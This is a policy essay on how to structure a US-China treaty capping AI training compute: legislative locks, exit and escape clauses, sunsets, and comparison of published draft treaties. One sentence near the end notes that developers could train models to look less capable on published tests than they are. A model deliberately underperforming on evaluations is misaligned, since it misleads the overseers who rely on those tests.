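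Consensus became much harder to reach after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, because Russia could block any addition to the lists. By 2024 the United States, Britain, Japan and several other members had worked around this by adopting similar national controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment. The United States also waived its licence requirement for many exports to countries whose rules matched its own.

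They could leave Russia out because it makes very little of this equipment, but the United States could not leave China out of a training cap. If an AI agreement required both governments to approve each change to the cap, a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs could block changes as effectively as opposition from 34 senators could.

### Who gains from discretion

An official who can tighten a limit overnight can usually relax it just as fast, and the people with the best access to that official often want it relaxed. AI companies, their suppliers and generals can all reach a president or cabinet secretary directly, and the generals may argue that a rival's secret project forces the government to relax the limit. The people a dangerous model would put at risk are scattered, and most don't know that officials are considering a change.

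The American controls on China's access to chips show how a policy in executive hands can depend on which advisers have the president's support at the time. Bessent spent months pushing for a rule to close loopholes, such as Chinese companies renting advanced chips in other countries. Trump's wish for good relations with Xi and resistance from other advisers delayed the rule, according to L.A. Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026), and China had months to use the loopholes in the meantime. The Commerce Department issued the rule on 16 November, hours before Trump and Bessent left for Asia. The Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. No legislature caused the delay or ended it.

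A Senate vote would bring the argument into the open and force those who wanted a looser cap to persuade many people instead of one, though defenders of discretion can reply that companies and generals would still influence legislators. A cap that is too loose for six months may also permit a model that nobody can then recall, while developers can mostly earn back the money they lose if the cap is too strict for that long. This difference strengthens the case for making a cap easier to lower than to raise.

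China may care less than American lawyers do about whether Congress has voted. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told VOA that Trump's preferences would remain influential whatever the new Congress did, and that she did not expect Beijing to change its assessment of American policy much. This makes a deal with Trump valuable while he is in office. If he and Xi signed one at the summit expected in Florida in December 2026, the next president could drop it about 25 months later. That is long enough to test inspections and an interim cap, but a Chinese government asked to give up a major training programme would want to know what would happen to the deal after Trump left office.

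## Which parts to lock and which to leave open

A Chinese government that doubted whether a deal would outlast Trump could ask for a legislative lock on all of it. If the United States agreed, both countries would also be stuck with any mistakes the negotiators made. Political scientists have studied this trade-off for decades, mostly in trade and nuclear treaties. They recommend different amounts of flexibility depending on why a government might later want to change the terms.

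### Renegotiation, escape and exit

Governments sometimes sign an agreement without knowing who will gain most from it. Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, models governments that learn this only from experience with the agreement. The less they know at the start, the more they gain from a limited term with a renegotiation at the end. But if results also vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, they learn less from experience and renegotiation is worth less.

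Koremenos finds that the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty faced this kind of uncertainty and chose this solution. The treaty took effect in 1970 with a term of 25 years. When the term ended, the parties could extend the treaty for a fixed period or indefinitely, but the text did not provide for a vote to end it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

Governments would find it hard to learn how an AI cap was affecting each country's share of the gains. If Chinese models fell further behind American ones after two years, the cause might be the cap, export controls or a single discovery in an American laboratory. Governments would learn more from a first term about practical questions, such as whether inspectors can find chips.

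A government may also know what it gains from an agreement but expect occasional strong pressure to break the rules. An escape clause lets it suspend a promise temporarily without violating or ending the agreement. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) argues that using such a clause must carry a penalty, heavy enough that governments don't use it constantly but light enough that they don't abandon the agreement when the pressure becomes severe. Under world trade rules, for example, a country that used the escape clause to protect an industry had to compensate the exporters it hurt or face equivalent retaliation.

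In a simplified version of this argument, breaking the rule this year is worth b to a government, using the clause costs c, and the agreement's future is worth V. The government complies if b is less than c. If b is greater than c, it uses the clause and stays in the agreement, as long as c is less than V. If c is greater than V, it would rather leave than use the clause, so the clause has no effect.

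This works for trade because a government can remove an emergency tariff a year later, but it cannot take back a trained model. The data centre in the earlier example could complete about 30 training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP during a 90-day suspension of the cap. Escape clauses therefore suit the cap much less well than they suit duties whose breach a government can repair, such as a deadline for registering chips. Rosendorff and Milner mention that the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles, had no escape clause.

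Some governments want to leave a treaty. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, distinguishes leaving a treaty from cheating on it. A state that follows a treaty's exit clause acts lawfully and in public, and it remains responsible for any violations before it left. States also use exit as leverage. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, in 1984 and returned in 2003 after the agency dealt with its complaints. If the parties to an AI agreement could not amend the cap through the formal procedure, they would probably threaten to leave in order to change it.

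A right to leave can also persuade states to join. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out the usual reasoning. An exit clause insures a state against the others leaving or circumstances changing, and a long notice period protects the others from a sudden departure. Withdrawal terms vary widely. A member can leave the International Monetary Fund at any time, as Huikuri (2023) notes, while the Energy Charter Treaty keeps protecting existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, analysed notice periods in 86 agreements. The four months Finke recommends for AI would be at the 28th percentile, so most of those agreements require longer notice.

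Making an agreement more durable can delay its signing. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist James Fearon models states that first bargain over the terms and then have to enforce them. The longer they expect a deal to last, the more each has to gain from better terms, so they hold out longer before agreeing. Rosendorff and Milner argue that escape clauses reduce this problem by making the initial division of gains less permanent.

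### A simple model of the trade-off

A rough formula puts the danger of losing the agreement and the danger of outdated terms on one scale:

expected loss = (chance of abandonment × harm of abandonment) + (harm per month of outdated terms × months to revise).

Suppose that the cap needs one revision over the period, that abandoning the agreement does 100 units of harm, and that each month under an outdated cap does 1 unit. These numbers, like those in the table, are invented for illustration.

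| Design | Chance of abandonment | Months to revise | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full lock-in: legislatures must approve exit and every revision | 10% | 60 | 10 + 60 = 70 |
| Full executive discretion | 50% | 1 | 50 + 1 = 51 |
| Locked exit with delegated annexes | 15% | 9 | 15 + 9 = 24 |

Locking the exit and delegating the annexes does best here, but the ranking depends on how bad abandonment is compared with an outdated cap. Full executive discretion would do best if abandonment were less harmful than about 23 months under an outdated cap. That could happen if the cap aged so quickly that it hardly restrained anyone after two years. Full lock-in would do best only if abandonment were worse than 1,020 months, or 85 years, under an outdated cap.

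Locks may also prevent governments from reaching an agreement, as Fearon's model suggests. Suppose that failing to sign is as harmful as abandonment and that governments would certainly sign a deal that left everything to executives. The mixed design would still be better than executive discretion unless its locks raised the chance of failing to sign above about 36 percent.

The formula leaves out the chance that a quick revision is a mistake. It also treats the two kinds of harm as separate, although a government that cannot get a bad cap corrected is more likely to leave. Accounting for that link would raise the 10 percent figure for full lock-in. But the 15 percent figure for the mixed design is probably the least reliable in the table.

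### Ending the agreement without withdrawing

The 15 percent figure is based on the assumption that a president who wants to end the agreement must formally withdraw. If officials can change the cap through an annex, the president could instead ask China to accept a cap of 10³⁰ FLOP, and no exit veto would apply.

In the example, the mixed design is worse than full discretion once the total chance of abandonment exceeds 42 percent. Suppose the annex adds 20 percentage points to that chance, because China would agree to a very high cap only some of the time. The expected loss then rises from 24 to 44, which is still lower than the 51 under full discretion. If each government could raise its own cap alone, the annex might add 40 points, which would bring the loss to 64, and the exit veto would have achieved very little.

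Officials can also loosen a cap without changing the number, by exempting certain projects, narrowing the definition of a training run or counting operations differently. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors count either the total operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. If the parties dropped the total and counted an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, a developer training entirely in 8-bit could perform twice as many operations under the same cap.

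A president could get around a congressional veto on withdrawal by accepting changes that gut the agreement. To prevent this, Congress could define withdrawal, when it approves the agreement, to include accepting any change that would allow a training run larger than, say, ten times the cap it approved. The president would then need the same vote to accept such a change as to leave the agreement.

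### Easy to tighten, hard to loosen

Requiring legislative approval only to raise the cap, as suggested earlier, would keep the speed of a delegated annex while removing most of the danger.

The rule needs a test for loosening, and a workable one is whether a change would allow any training run that the agreement previously prohibited. This would cover exemptions and new counting methods as well as a higher cap. A fixed cap also becomes looser as training becomes more efficient, even if no one changes it, so the rule works best with the falling default described earlier. Keeping the cap above its scheduled level would then count as loosening.

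A legislative lock on raising the cap has an advantage over a legislative veto on exit. Either government can leave the agreement on its own, so a congressional veto over American withdrawal does nothing to keep China in. But if raising the cap requires both governments' consent, a legislative lock in one country protects the cap in both, and it would matter much less that China's legislature is a weak check on its leaders.

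The cap could become too strict and stay that way. Suppose experts estimate the right cap every six months for five years, and their estimates are typically off by a factor of two in either direction. Governments adopt every estimate below the current cap and reject every one above it. Even if the right level never changed, the cap would end up at about a third of that level, because it would stay at the lowest of the ten estimates.

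Some people would also profit from keeping the cap where it is. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Under a cap at that level, the owners of those models would have much less to fear from new competitors. Finke expects some actors to work to keep limits in place even after AI development has become safe. If relaxing the limits depended on an absence of AI incidents, someone could stage incidents to prevent it.

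A lock against loosening could discourage tightening. Governments will accept a precautionary cut more readily if they can reverse it when the danger turns out to be smaller than they feared. If they would need Congress to undo it, they may refuse the cut and wait for stronger evidence.

One answer is a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless governments renew it. A sunset on the whole agreement guarantees that somebody will reconsider it, but Finke notes that developers who expect it to lapse can spend the last months preparing for larger training runs. Lobbyists would also know when to apply pressure, and a president who wanted to leave could decline to renew the agreement without triggering an exit veto.

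Applying the sunset to individual cuts would be safer. A cut below the scheduled cap could lapse after two years unless both governments renewed it. If it lapsed, the cap would return to the falling schedule, not to its level before the cut. Governments could accept a precautionary cut knowing that it was temporary and that letting it expire would not end the agreement.

Scheduled reviews are milder, because they oblige governments to meet but not to change anything. Negotiators could give reviews more force by limiting governments' options, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. At a five-year review, for instance, the parties could choose between the existing schedule and a slower one prepared by experts. If they could not agree, the existing schedule would continue. The parties would then regularly consider the case for relaxation without letting the agreement lapse.

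### Two published designs

Scher and colleagues and Finke both assume a cap on training compute, but they differ on almost everything examined here.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Raising the cap | Technical body or Executive Council; either leading state can block it | When the parties' agreed conditions are met |
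| Review | Every three years | At the end of the term |
| Notice to leave | 12 months | 4 months |

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP.

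Article IV lets the technical body change these thresholds, subject to the American and Chinese vetoes described earlier. Article XIV lets the Executive Council amend the main text by consensus. Other parties would receive the proposed amendment with an explanation but would have no vote. They could attend the reviews held every three years.

In their commentary, Scher and colleagues say the consensus rule protects the agreement against short-term pressure to relax it. The rule does stop one government from relaxing the agreement alone, but the two governments together could raise the cap to any level. These articles would not require either of them to consult a legislature first.

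Leaving would be much harder. During the 12-month notice period, a departing state would have to give up or disable every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, along with its advanced chipmaking equipment. Other states could still sabotage or attack its AI facilities later if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. This is harsh for smaller members, because two other governments could change their obligations and they could not leave with their chips. It also seems very unlikely that the United States would dismantle its data centres to comply with a treaty it was leaving.

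A related draft has the opposite voting problem. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a council of 15 members without vetoes. If they cannot reach consensus on a new cap within 24 hours, a majority of those voting decides. With the minimum of ten members present, six could change the cap over the objections of both the United States and China. Exempting a particular activity requires a two-thirds majority, so a group too small to exempt one medical project could raise the cap for everyone.

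Finke would impose limits immediately and decide later when to relax them. During the five-year term, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions in time, they could agree to a two-year extension or let the agreement end.

This gives governments time to learn, as Koremenos recommends, but a deadlock favours those who want no limits. Finke assumes that 33 governments sign: China and all of NATO's members. If each had a 98 percent chance of accepting the conditions in time, independently of the others, there would be only a 51 percent chance that they all did. Finke suggests a variation that requires consent only from a chosen group of signatories, and that seems close to essential.

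Finke recommends a withdrawal clause only if some outside state has a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. In proposing a four-month notice period, he assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's build-up. If they could monitor chips worldwide, they would detect a build-up earlier and could accept a longer notice period.

Neither design covers domestic ratification in any detail. The closing articles of the draft by Scher and colleagues cover revision and withdrawal, but not how states ratify the agreement or when it enters into force. The commentary does mention that Congress passed laws to carry out the chemical weapons and ozone treaties. Similar laws for an AI agreement would have to be ready early, because the parties would have only 120 days after entry into force to find every large cluster and move it into declared facilities.

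Finke discusses the consent of "signatories" without distinguishing governments from their legislatures. The two-year extension would be easy for the United States because the Senate could approve it in advance, as it did with New START's extension. The relaxation conditions would be harder because senators might refuse to approve terms that nobody had written yet. If senators insisted on a later vote and it took two years, the organisation would have to finish its work by the end of the third year.

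### Part by part

The table shows which parts of an agreement led by the United States and China to lock and which to leave open. "Technical body" means a group of experts the parties appoint, and "schedule" means the default level of the cap, which falls over time.

| Part | Who decides on a change | Voting rule | Domestic consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | All parties | Unanimity | Full ratification |
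| Core ban on training above the cap | All parties | Two-thirds, including both leading states | Full ratification |
| Inspection rights | All parties | Two-thirds, including both leading states | Full ratification |
| Threshold, on or below the schedule | Technical body | Scheduled cuts are automatic; either leading state can block a further cut | Regulator's order under an existing statute |
| Threshold, above the schedule | United States and China | Both must agree | Legislative vote; in the US, an act of Congress |
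| Definitions and counting rules | Technical body if the change tightens the cap; both leading states if it loosens it | As for the threshold | As for the threshold |
| Test methods | Technical body | Majority of its experts | None |
| Exit | The departing state | Its own decision, with 12 months' notice | Legislative vote |

This is stricter than the earlier suggestion to let experts set the cap as high as four times the default. Experts could still recommend an increase, but legislators would have to approve it.

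A broad statement of purpose seems less risky than a narrow one. A narrow purpose ties the agreement to today's understanding of the danger, and a single government can stop the others from correcting it. A purpose broad enough to last can also justify almost any new power, but the core ban would still limit what officials could do under it.

The core ban might cover the wrong activity. If developers got most of their gains from computation after training, the parties would have to ratify a new ban while the old one achieved little. The original ban could also cover running models, but it would then affect ordinary businesses that use AI, and legislatures would be more reluctant to approve it.

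Inspection rights are of little use if the inspected state can veto an inspection. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, an inspection of a suspected site needs the Executive Council's consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council votes against it within 12 hours. Governments will object that rivals could use inspections to spy on laboratories and military sites. An annual limit, such as the 20 inspections per country that Scher and colleagues propose, would help.

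China would have good reason to object to the rule on raising the threshold, because Congress could keep the cap low after both governments had agreed to raise it. American negotiators could point out that China would have its own veto over any increase, but they would probably still have to offer a slower schedule or other concessions.

It is hard to decide which changes to definitions loosen the cap. A new counting method might tighten the limit for one type of chip and loosen it for another. Under the test suggested above, any such change would count as loosening and need a legislative vote, so useful corrections might wait for years. The technical body could avoid some of these votes by lowering the cap enough, in the same decision, to keep every previously prohibited run prohibited.

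Experts who choose the test methods will influence the threshold even though no legislature has approved their choice. Publishing the methods would let outsiders check them, but developers could then train models to look less capable on the tests than they are. The experts will probably have to keep some tests secret, so outsiders will have to trust people whom the two leading governments helped to appoint.

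The exit rule should also specify what happens when a state cancels its notice. North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice a day before it was due to take effect. In 2003 it revived the notice and claimed that only one day remained. Many other parties never accepted this claim. An AI agreement could avoid such a dispute by requiring a state that cancels its notice to serve the full notice period if it later decides to leave.

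A year's notice and a legislative vote may be too slow if an outside state starts to overtake the members. Members could start building data centres at once, since a compute cap would not prevent that, but they might need permission to train above the cap before the year was over. The treaty could raise the cap automatically to the size of the largest run an outsider had completed, once both leading governments accepted the evidence. Congress would have to approve this exception in advance. The exception would let an outsider raise the limit for everyone, and governments that wanted a higher cap might exaggerate their intelligence reports. But without one, the members would have a strong reason to leave or cheat, and the agreement might lose its cap.
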